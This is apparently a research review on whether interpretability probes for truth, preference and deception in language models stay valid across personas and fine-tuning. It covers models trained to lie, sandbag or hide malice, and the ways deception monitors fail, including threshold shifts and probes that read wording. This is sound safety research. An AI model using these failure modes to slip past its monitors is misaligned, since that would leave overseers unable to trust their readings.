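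The effects were similar but weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test Qwen on the consciousness conversation because it got only 52% of those questions right even without the conversation.

They also tried steering, using a direction fitted at the token just before the answer. Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior context, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. The reversal shows that steering can work in one long context and fail in another. It doesn't show whether the factuality probe's own direction influences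 answers, because that direction is different and was read at a different token. Steering with the preference probe, by contrast, pushed choices the same way under all seven personas.

### A changed preference or a changed meaning

If a preference probe's readings flip under an evil persona, the probe may still be measuring preference correctly. If the persona really does prefer harmful tasks, η_h − η_b has changed sign, and the readings should flip too. But a flip could also mean that the probe is measuring something else in the new context.

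The model's choices can help settle this. Its choice within a pair depends on η_h − η_b, which the difference in readings is supposed to reflect. We can therefore use choices to determine what sign the difference in readings should have, but not its size, because the unit of the utility scale is arbitrary.

Truth doesn't change with the persona. Sound can't travel through a vacuum even on opposite day, so a probe whose margin becomes negative is no longer measuring truth in that context. Since the margins mostly followed Gemma's answers, the probe seems to measure something closer to what counts as correct in the current role.

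Even so, a flip doesn't show that the network has lost the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same on ally trials, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be reading either. They are always opposite on rival trials.

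Jayabahu measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the order is exactly reversed. A version of Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, lied to the rival on every trial tested. Probes fitted only on its ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. When a prompt told the ordinary model to lie instead, the ally-only probes scored 0.015 and the probes fitted on both scored 1.000. The probes fitted on both had about twice as many training examples and may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, the true bit was clearly recoverable from the activations that the ally-only probes ranked in reverse.

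Lampinen and colleagues also fitted their robust probe in mixed contexts, but it still flipped. Opposite day separates the truth from an answer that the user has asked for, but not from what a character sincerely maintains, which differs from the truth in the chakra conversation.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight existing probes confused an answer's truth with its likelihood, its compliance with an instruction, or its agreement with the active persona's beliefs. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that broke an instruction and false answers that followed one, passed all three.

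The same study shows why it helps to read both items in the same context. Von Klinski and colleagues collected true answers from the default assistant and false ones from characters such as a flat-earther. If each answer follows its own prompt, a probe can appear to detect falsehoods only because the flat-earther prompt lowers every reading. They therefore also placed both answers after the flat-earther prompt, so that a uniform shift would cancel. The probes failed especially often in this version.

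Refitting the probe in each context can also mislead. Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts and compared probes refitted for each prompt with one fixed probe. On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the fixed probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A study that refits its probe for every persona could therefore report a large change of meaning that comes from the refitting.

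Refitting a probe for each context can also hide a change in what a direction represents. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would output "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Accuracy was high under all three, and they infer that the model's factual information survives the instruction to deceive. But they trained separate probes for each instruction, so the result shows that the output can be decoded under each one, but not whether any one direction keeps its meaning across them.

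Role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's readings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared false statements that historical figures would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false statements they would have rejected. The study reports differences between the two kinds because the chat format shifts all of a truth probe's readings. Under prompts for 15 historical characters, readings always fell less for the believed statements than for the rejected ones. The probe therefore responded to the character's beliefs, but the study concludes that prompting changed the model's representation of truth very little. The chakra conversation may have had a stronger effect because its pretence was less explicit, which would fit the weak effect of the stories. The studies also used different models, and this one relied mainly on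 Llama 3.3 70B.

### The architectural argument for fixed directions

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers forces some directions to keep their meaning in every context. Attention heads pass information on through fixed matrices. Another fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if it appears in more than one context and a single linear readout recovers its value in all of them. In simplified form, the second condition is

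w·x(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where x(c) is the activations in context c, f(c) is the feature's value there and g is some function. If two contexts share the same value, w·x must be the same for both, so their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context.

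The definition assumes what a probe researcher wants to test. It requires the same readout to return the same number for the same value in every context, without error, which is a stronger condition than strict invariance. The theorem establishes what follows if truth or preference is communicable in this sense, but gives no reason to think either is.

Saurez and colleagues also describe the direction as fixed while the magnitude along it varies with context. If the magnitude can differ between contexts where the feature has the same value, we can't compare readings across those contexts, though we might still be able to tell whether the feature is present.

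The experiments used categories such as animals, countries and emotions. On four of the tasks, they compared Llama 3 8B's activations for class names with its activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the task, the activations for class names were more similar to those for descriptions of the same class than to those for descriptions of other classes. This is good evidence that some directions stay similar when the wording changes. None of the tasks tested truth or preference, or varied the character the model was playing.

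The architecture does guarantee one fixed readout, since the same direction in the final activations always raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No". So the answer a model is about to give is a better candidate for an invariant direction than the truth is. But the upcoming answer can't fully explain the flips, because Lampinen and colleagues took their readings after the answer, and Jayabahu changed which letter stood for which bit on every trial. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because their activations pass through nonlinear steps before they affect the output. Saurez and colleagues accept that features acting through nonlinear parts of the network may not be invariant. These nonlinear steps could explain how one steering direction had opposite effects before and after the chakra conversation.

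Jayabahu's mixed-context probes come closest to a direct test. In the game with a stated bit, they ranked held-out rival trials perfectly by the true bit. Jayabahu did not keep their scores for held-out ally trials, so we can't tell whether a single direction works for both roles, as a communicable feature would require. Jayabahu also applied these probes, unchanged, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. On the reward-trained Gemma, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The true bit was linearly readable in both tasks, but the direction that worked on rival trials in the first failed in the second. A probe fitted on both tasks might have found a direction that works in each, but we couldn't infer from the theorem whether it would work in a third.

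## Experiments on fine-tuned models

Unlike a persona prompt, fine-tuning can change the space in which a probe takes its readings. Suppose fine-tuning alters every activation x in the same simple way, through a matrix A that rotates or stretches the space and a constant displacement c:

x′ = Ax + c

A probe fitted before the fine-tuning then returns

w·x′ + b = (Aᵀw)·x + w·c + b

The term w·c shifts every reading equally, as a persona prompt can. The probe also behaves as if its weights were Aᵀw instead of w. If A makes every activation 1.5 times as long, the gaps between tasks' readings grow by half. A rotation can distort the readings more. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, p for preference and q for the length of the task, and the probe reads only p. A quarter turn takes (p, q) to (−q, p), so the old probe now returns −q. The transfer correlation could fall to zero even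 though the model represents every preference as precisely as before. The model's choices wouldn't reveal the change either, as long as the matrices in later layers were rotated to match.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones on four base models. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model, a chat model and one trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on unseen types of request changed by at most 0.027. If rotation were the only problem and each class were spread equally in all directions, the probes on the imitation-trained models would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes (the cosine of the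 angle). They kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was orthogonal to the probe's weights. Directions unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, which suggests a general movement of the representation space.

The probes' rankings held up better than their absolute readings. With the threshold set at zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the imitation-trained ones. The AUROC for separating these requests from toxic ones hardly fell, and it rose in two of the four model families. The extra false positives suggest that the readings shifted upward, because multiplying them by a positive constant would not move any of them across zero. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model processes it, so this shift looks like intercept bias.

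How much fine-tuning changes a model's activations also depends on the kind of training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. After imitation training, the similarities were between 0.79 and 0.96.

### Trained characters on Llama and a trained sadist on Qwen

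Gilg and colleagues tested their preference probes on fine-tuned characters in two experiments, with conflicting results. In the first, they fitted a probe on the ordinary instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to each fine-tuned Llama character without a persona prompt. In all 11 cases, the probe's readings correlated with the character's utilities more strongly than the instruct model's utilities did. The paper describes the set as eleven characters plus a misaligned one but names only ten others, so the 11 cases probably include the misaligned character.

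The misaligned model, which its makers trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, showed the largest gain. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the instruct model's utilities and at +0.25 with the probe's readings. The figures for the prompted evil persona on Gemma were almost the same. In both cases, a probe can beat this baseline while its readings mostly reflect the Assistant's preferences.

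The researchers tried five layers and based the comparison on the best one for each character. With 1,000 tasks, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.03, and picking the best of five would add roughly that much by luck. Luck can't explain a gap of 0.39, although it might explain a very small gain for some other character. In practice, though, someone monitoring a new character would have to choose the layer without knowing the character's utilities. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* described an earlier test of some of these characters, done before the misaligned one was available, and noted that transfer worked less well for those that differed more from the Assistant.

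In the second experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples. Half were a sadist's replies, and half were harmful medical and financial advice, which they added to keep the model coherent. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and lost only about a point on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. At layer 38, a probe fitted on the Assistant correlated at 0.94 with the Assistant's utilities but at −0.10 with the sadist's. A probe fitted on the sadist correlated at 0.71 with the sadist's utilities and at 0.05 with the Assistant's.

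| | Characters on Llama-3.1-8B | Sadist on Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt during recording | None | Sadist prompt |
| Layer | Best of five for each character | Layer 38 |
| Correlation between the two sets of utilities | Reported | Not reported |
| Transfer from the Assistant probe | Above the baseline in every case; +0.25 for the misaligned model | −0.10 |
| Transfer in the other direction | Not reported | +0.05 |

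The design can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the prompt, because the activations and utilities for the fine-tuned sadist come from the model with a sadist prompt in front of each task. It therefore can't establish that preferences trained into the weights use a different direction from prompted ones. Gilg and colleagues lean toward that conclusion, though they leave open whether the result would hold for other models or other kinds of training. They don't test the fine-tuned model without the prompt or the original Qwen with it. The second comparison matters especially because the main test of transfer between prompted personas used Gemma, so we don't know what correlation to expect from a prompted sadist on Qwen. Even on Gemma, an earlier probe reached a correlation of only −0.16 for the same sadistic character, with no change to the weights.

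Qwen is also about fifteen times as large as the Llama model and has a different design. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model might represent all its characters' preferences with a shared set of directions, while a large one has room to keep them separate. The training data also differ. Half of the sadist's examples came from another kind of misbehaviour, so the model may have learned something other than a taste for cruelty.

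Noisy utilities are a less convincing explanation. Refusals disturb the fitting, since a refused pair of tasks doesn't reveal a preference, and the researchers blame them for part of the sadist probe's lower accuracy. But if some probe reaches 0.71 against the sadist's utilities, noise in those utilities can't shrink any other correlation to less than 0.71 of its true size. A true transfer correlation of 0.44, the average among prompted personas, would still appear as at least 0.31. And when the sadist's probe is applied to the Assistant, the test utilities are the Assistant's clean ones, yet the correlation is only 0.05. (Noise in the sadist's utilities could have made that probe worse, but not bad enough to stop it from reaching 0.71 on its own persona.)

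The missing baseline, the correlation between the two personas' utilities, is a bigger obstacle. It may be strongly negative, because the sadist ranks harmful requests among its favourite topics and mathematics last, roughly the reverse of the Assistant's order. Suppose a probe's readings are the training persona's utilities plus k times those of the persona being read. If the baseline is −0.4, correlations of −0.10 and +0.05 correspond to k of about 0.3 and 0.45, close to the 0.4 for the prompted evil persona on Gemma. If the baseline is −0.15, they correspond to only 0.05 and 0.2. The same results could mean ordinary transfer or almost none, and the researchers could find out which by calculating the baseline from data they already have.

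### Undoing a rotation before testing transfer

A failed transfer could also come from a change like the quarter turn, in which the model keeps its representation of preference but moves it. Leask and Al Moubayed developed a method called probing by analogy that can help detect this. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of the activations for a set of inputs, and find that as few as ten inputs can be enough to preserve the probe's performance. Someone could then run the same inputs through the fine-tuned model and sum the new activations using the old weights. If fine-tuning only rotated the space, the rebuilt direction would rotate with it, and the rebuilt probe would give the same readings as before.

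Leask and Al Moubayed report that their probes are unaffected by any affine transformation, including stretches and constant displacements as well as rotations. With this method they show that the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate, and that in some cases simple transformations of parts of the space cause part of a probe's failure on a fine-tuned model. Given those limits, we can't assume that such transformations explain the sadist. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes a similar approach and moves probes between models through a shared space.

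For preference probes, this suggests a test:

1. Choose anchor items that the original and the fine-tuned character should value equally, and run them through both models.
2. Use them to fit a map that takes the fine-tuned model's activations back to the original model's.
3. Apply the map to the activations for a separate set of tasks, and read those with the original probe.
4. Correlate the readings with the fine-tuned character's own utilities, and compare the result with the correlation without the map and with the utility baseline.

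If the anchors included harmful requests, the map would learn to turn the sadist's activations for those requests into the Assistant's. The probe would then indicate that the sadist dislikes harm, because the map had erased the difference we wanted to measure. Plain factual sentences or simple sums might be safer anchors. But if the anchors are all alike, they provide no information about how the parts of the space that only other tasks use have changed, so a low correlation after mapping wouldn't prove that the character represents preferences differently.

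The map also needs restrictions, because a full matrix for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096² (almost 17 million) entries, while 1,000 anchors supply only about 4 million numbers. A researcher could allow only rotations, or fit the map within the few hundred directions along which activations vary most. If the correlation then rose from −0.10 to something like 0.4 on tasks outside the anchor set, the most likely explanation for the original failure would be that the representation had moved.

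Such a result would still apply only to the ranking of tasks. The map includes a constant offset, fitted so that the anchors' activations match in the two models. Comparing the characters' average preferences would therefore require assuming that they value the anchors equally.

### Models trained to err for Bob

An older experiment has a cleaner design because the researchers knew exactly which falsehoods they had trained into the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of questions. Each of the 96 fine-tuned models answers correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic errors when "Bob" appears. In the arithmetic sets, for example, Bob's answer is the true result with its first digit raised by one.

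The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts only and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model's output matches the correct answer, so a probe could learn either. In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept tracking the correct answer on Bob's prompts. In later layers, they sometimes followed the output instead. The best method, which compares the activations for a "true" and a "false" answer to each question, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, when fitted on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. For comparison, probes fitted to Bob's erroneous labels scored 0.53, and probes fitted to the truth on Alice's prompts scored 0.87.

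Jayabahu's game, in which a model tells the truth to an ally and lies to a rival, gave the opposite result. Probes fitted on truthful trials ranked the lying trials almost perfectly backwards. One likely reason is that the rival always gets the exact opposite of the truth, whereas Mallen and colleagues deliberately avoided simple negation, so Bob's answers follow their own rule and sometimes agree with Alice's. The choice of layer may also matter.

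Alice and Bob share one set of weights in the quirky models, and Mallen and colleagues fitted every probe after the fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test a probe across a change of weights. It is closer to a test with a persona prompt that the model has learned to respond to especially strongly. The transfer from Alice to Bob is also less surprising given their check with random directions. They drew random probes, flipped each one if necessary so that it ranked Alice's easy answers better than chance, and found that a slight majority generalized to Bob in the direction of the truth. A probe in these models can therefore transfer without having found a special truth direction. AUROC also doesn't change when a probe's readings are shifted or stretched, so it wouldn't have revealed a lower average reading under Bob.

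### Truth probes after role-play and after emergent misalignment

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares models with different weights. Some were trained to play historical figures. Others have emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious more generally. This training changed the behavior of Llama 3.3 70B modestly, and the model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions.

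This training changed the truth direction substantially. Truth probes fitted before and after it had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. For ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character's replies, the similarity was about 0.97 in one of the study's analyses and 0.82 in another. It was 0.40 for Open Character Training, a longer procedure in which the model also writes about itself in character.

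To compare levels despite the rotation, the study fits a new truth probe to each model and puts its readings on a common scale, much as someone marks a new thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water:

calibrated reading = (reading − F) / (T − F)

Here F and T are the probe's average readings for known false and known true statements in the same model. After calibration, known falsehoods average 0 and known truths average 1 in every model. Multiplying all of a model's readings by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the calibrated readings, so the method corrects for unequal loadings and intercepts, provided that the models treat the known statements alike. Preference probes can't be calibrated this way, because nobody knows of two tasks that every persona values at exactly 0 and 1.

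The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The lift is the rise in the calibrated reading for false statements that fit the character. To measure behavior, the researchers had the model assert one of these statements, then either challenged the statement ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depends on it.

| Training | Lift | Defends the statement | Reasons from the statement |
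|---|---|---|---|
| On a character's replies | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* quotes a typical exchange in which a model trained on Darwin's replies asserts that a luminiferous aether carries light. When challenged, the model admits in Darwin's voice that it is no physicist. A misaligned model is more likely to repeat its claim when challenged.

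The lift matches the behavior in the first row, but not in the other two. Open Character Training makes a model defend its falsehoods slightly more often than emergent misalignment does, but its lift is less than half as large. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the lift for emergent misalignment covers false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, the kind that rose most, while its behavioral rates cover thirteen kinds of statement. The +0.12 also matches the study's figure elsewhere for layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text couldn't separate true statements from false ones in chat format. The corresponding figure at layer 56 is 0.20.

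In the models trained to play historical characters, the probe's readings were also related to whether the model would defend individual false statements. The probability of defending a false statement rose from about 7% for readings one standard deviation below the mean to 27% for readings one standard deviation above it. The correlation was positive for 14 of the 15 characters, but it was only 0.21, so a single reading doesn't reliably predict whether the model will defend a particular statement.

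Calibration can't correct a bias that affects only one kind of statement. If the probe partly detects how likely a sentence is to appear, and the misaligned model now assigns high probability to praise for mass murderers, the readings for those statements will rise even if the model still represents them as false. The study acknowledges that its probes may track likelihood or coherence. However, readings for neutral statements hardly changed, so a uniform shift can't explain the result. Refitting can't explain it either, because the original model's probe showed increases at least as large as those from the refitted probes.

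For Open Character Training, the choice of probe did matter. With refitted probes, scores rose for the characters' falsehoods and fell for modern facts the characters would have rejected. The original probe showed only the rise. The models' behaviour supports the refitted probes, since the trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The original probe probably missed the fall because the truth direction had turned so far.

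### Reading a mean shift as a change of character

Researchers also keep one direction fixed and track how a model's average reading along it changes during training. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers now use them to monitor fine-tuning, among other things. To extract one, they prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and use a judge model to discard replies that fail to do so. The vector is the average activation over the first set of replies minus the average over the second. Lu and colleagues summarise this earlier work as showing that post-training can shift a model's character along such directions, often in unexpected ways.

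If v is the vector and m is a model's average activation over a fixed set of prompts, the shift along it is

v·(m_after − m_before) / ‖v‖

In the factor model, this equals

(ν_after − ν_before) + (λ_after α_after − λ_before α_before)

where α is now the average strength of the trait. Only if both the loading and the intercept have stayed the same does the shift reduce to λ(α_after − α_before). To interpret it as a change of character, a researcher therefore needs scalar invariance between the two sets of weights.

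The usual behavioral check is to have a judge model score replies for the trait. If models whose readings rose more also behave worse, the vector tracks the trait across models. But a correlation across models, like one across tasks, is unaffected by a constant shift in the readings. If any fine-tuning raised the "evil" reading by the same amount, a harmlessly trained model would look more evil than its parent despite the correlation. A researcher could estimate this shift by fine-tuning on bland data, confirming that the resulting model behaves no worse, and measuring the change in its reading. It also helps to have the parent and fine-tuned models process the same replies. Otherwise, a higher reading may only reflect crueller text, which could be detected without a probe by reading the replies.

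Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, provide the best evidence that these directions survive large changes in weights. They extracted vectors for four traits at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and used them to steer the finished chat model. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining could increase a trait in the finished model's replies, as scored by a judge, even though the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

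That causal check is stronger evidence than a correlation, but like the steering of task choices, it doesn't measure intercepts. Raw readings are also hard to compare because the typical length of the activations varies substantially between checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore scale each push to the activation length of the model they are steering. Without a similar correction to the readings, a model whose activations had doubled in length would show twice the difference between a cruel reply and a kind one. Dividing by the typical length would correct for the difference in scale but not for a constant shift in the readings. The researchers think an apparent increase in evil after the first stage of post-training probably reflects easier extraction rather than a real change.

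The same requirements apply to emotion vectors. Gilg and colleagues describe work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing average activations over stories about different emotions, and showed by steering that the directions causally shape what the model writes. To infer from a lower average reading for "calm" that post-training had made a model less calm, a researcher would also need equal loadings and intercepts before and after post-training. Fixed stories about other people could serve as anchors, because a passage about a calm fisherman describes the same emotion whichever model processes it. If the reading for the fisherman falls as much as the reading for the model's own replies, the fall probably comes from the measurement and not from the model's character.

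## Tests of detection probes on unfamiliar data

Detection probes sort cases into two classes, such as lies and honest answers. People can label these cases without using the probe, but they can't look up how calm a model is or how much a persona likes a task, so detection probes are easier to check than probes for those properties. Researchers usually report the result as AUROC, which for a deception probe is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest answer.

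### AUROC and fixed thresholds

Suppose a deception probe reads six answers from the Assistant and six from a salesman persona. The salesman's prompt lowers every reading by 0.5, and any reading above 0.75 triggers an alarm.

| | Honest answers | Lies | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Salesman | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
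| Both pooled | | | 0.92 | 3 of 6 |

The AUROC is 1 for each persona because a uniform shift can't change the order of that persona's readings. But the alarm misses every lie the salesman tells. When the two personas are pooled, the shift puts three of the 36 pairs of a lie and an honest answer in the wrong order. This lowers the AUROC only to 0.92, which many people would find acceptable.

Pooling answers across personas can also make a useless probe look good. Suppose a villain lies in 90% of its answers and the Assistant in 10%, and the probe separates lies from honest answers no better than chance within either persona. If the villain's prompt raises all of the villain's readings above the Assistant's, pooling equal numbers of answers from each gives an AUROC of 0.90, because most of the lies come from the villain and most of the honest answers from the Assistant.

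A high AUROC in every context doesn't show that one threshold suits them all. When Tsatsos transferred safety probes to fine-tuned models, the probes' AUROCs hardly fell, but their false alarms at a fixed threshold increased.

One partial correction is to give the readings a meaningful zero. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) subtract each probe's median reading on a control set of ordinary instructions. This makes different probes easier to compare, but it subtracts the same constant in every context, so it wouldn't help with the salesman. To use the ordinary instructions as anchors for him, a tester would have to give them to him too and assume that he answers them honestly.

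### Deception probes on new datasets

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A test in August 2026 used three of Apollo's datasets on five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets cover role-played situations with a chance to lie, the concealment of insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). For each model, a separate probe was trained on each dataset and then applied to the other two. Each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out cases from the training dataset, while the mean over all 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468.

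Some of the probes behind that average did consistently worse than chance. Probes fitted on role-playing and applied to sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, so they usually gave honest answers higher readings than deceptive ones. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, close to chance. Intercept bias can't explain a reversed ranking within one dataset, so this is a configural failure. The role-playing answers are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice, so the probes may have learned features of style that accompany lying in one dataset and honesty in the other.

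Model size explains only part of the contrast with Apollo's figures. Apollo's best-known probe learned from simple facts, each paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, so the wording of the reply was the same in both classes. It did well on insider trading and sandbagging, neither of which was in its training data. The small models read replies that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and a model may represent another model's lie differently from its own.

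How a probe is fitted affects its results too. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) also fitted a role-playing probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging. Their AUROC was 0.606, which is still poor, against 0.157 for the same model in the August test. They used a layer about halfway through the network instead of about a quarter of the way through, rescaled the activations, and used a different number of labelled replies. The reversal in the August test is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

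Probes on large models can also fail on unfamiliar data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes fitted to Llama-3.3-70B on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts or events in fiction, generalised well to the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, and no better on a set in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues label true statements in that set as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe fitted on it scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, which is less surprising given the reversed labels. Labels make a detection probe easier to check, but the people who write them must decide what counts as deception.

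Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each one. A direction that works on all the domains can therefore exist even when training on any single dataset doesn't find it. The cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in cross-domain AUROC, but weighting that similarity by the covariance of the test activations raised the figure to 98%. This supports the argument that the low cosines between personas' preference probes are weak evidence about whether those probes measure the same construct.

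Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's instructions to train a probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes fitted separately to each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information about deception, or at least about something correlated with it. Among 2,000 probes with varied training set-ups, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the choice of training facts for 2.5%. Noël found a similar pattern for evaluation awareness.

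The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and bluffing. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset in hindsight raised the average to 0.797, while the best single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. In a fairer test on synthetic scenarios where the kind of deception was known, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. In one example, the model was prompted to act as Boeing's spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies classified it as honest. The generic probe may have been responding to a departure from the assigned role, as the truth probes of Lampinen and colleagues seemed to do.

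Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes that match those kinds. That is sensible for detection, but readings from different probes have no common scale, so we couldn't use them to compare how deceptive different personas are.

### Probes that read the wording

A deception probe can get a high AUROC by responding to text that mentions deception. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested this for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias by filtering out tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as system prompts that ask for it or written reasoning that mentions it. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. The study also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning the behaviour. On those models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias (0.74 in the unfiltered tests) and 0.51 for sandbagging (0.89 in the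 unfiltered tests).

An AUROC of 0.51 is barely above chance. Part of that drop may come from the extra training, which can shift a direction in the model's activations as well as remove the text. The filtering experiments don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that some probes mostly measure wording.

Success on a new dataset doesn't rule this out, because two datasets can share a vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes for malicious intent that had near-perfect AUROCs across datasets. Removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes for evaluation awareness responded mainly to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

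In the factor model, wording belongs to the specific factor, and a probe that relies on it can still look accurate while wording and construct are correlated. A persona prompt is likely to weaken that correlation, since it changes the model's wording as well as its preferences or beliefs. Detection studies would therefore benefit from a control like the text-encoder probe that Gilg and colleagues used.

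The problem is becoming more pressing, because developers most need to look inside a model when its text doesn't show its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team builds tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

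### Splitting a direction into shared and context-specific parts

If a probe mixes the construct with features of the context, one remedy is to estimate the two separately. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, do this with a method called CARE. For a case in context g, the reading is

w₀·x + r_g·x + b

where w₀ is a direction shared by all contexts, r_g is a residual direction for context g, orthogonal to w₀, and b is a constant that is the same everywhere. CARE fits all of these together from labelled examples. Someone who doesn't know the context, or is working in a new one, can drop r_g and use the shared direction with a constant of its own.

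One test used harmful and harmless requests to Gemma-2B, which were either direct or framed as role-play or hypotheticals. In training, 95% of the harmless requests were direct and 95% of the harmful ones were framed, so a probe could do well by detecting only the framing. The researchers then changed how often this pairing held. The table gives the percentage of requests that each probe classified correctly.

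| Cases that follow the training pairing | Ordinary logistic regression | CARE, shared direction only | CARE, shared direction and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 94.5 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| 50% | 70.8 | 86.8 | 70.4 |
| 5% | 46.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |

These figures are more informative than AUROCs because the cut-off stays fixed across both contexts. The first and last rows imply that the ordinary probe was right about 97% of the time when the pairing held and about 44% when it didn't, compared with about 92% and 81% for the shared direction. The ordinary probe's mistakes look like intercept bias, as if the framing raised its reading of every request, harmful or not.

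Three other methods kept a single direction and penalised uneven performance across contexts. In the last row of the table, they would have scored between 47.0% and 47.5%, barely better than ordinary logistic regression. On WildGuard, a separate dataset held out from all the methods, the shared direction classified 79.7% of requests correctly, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. CARE doesn't always work, though. On one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction scored only 44.5% with the pairing reversed.

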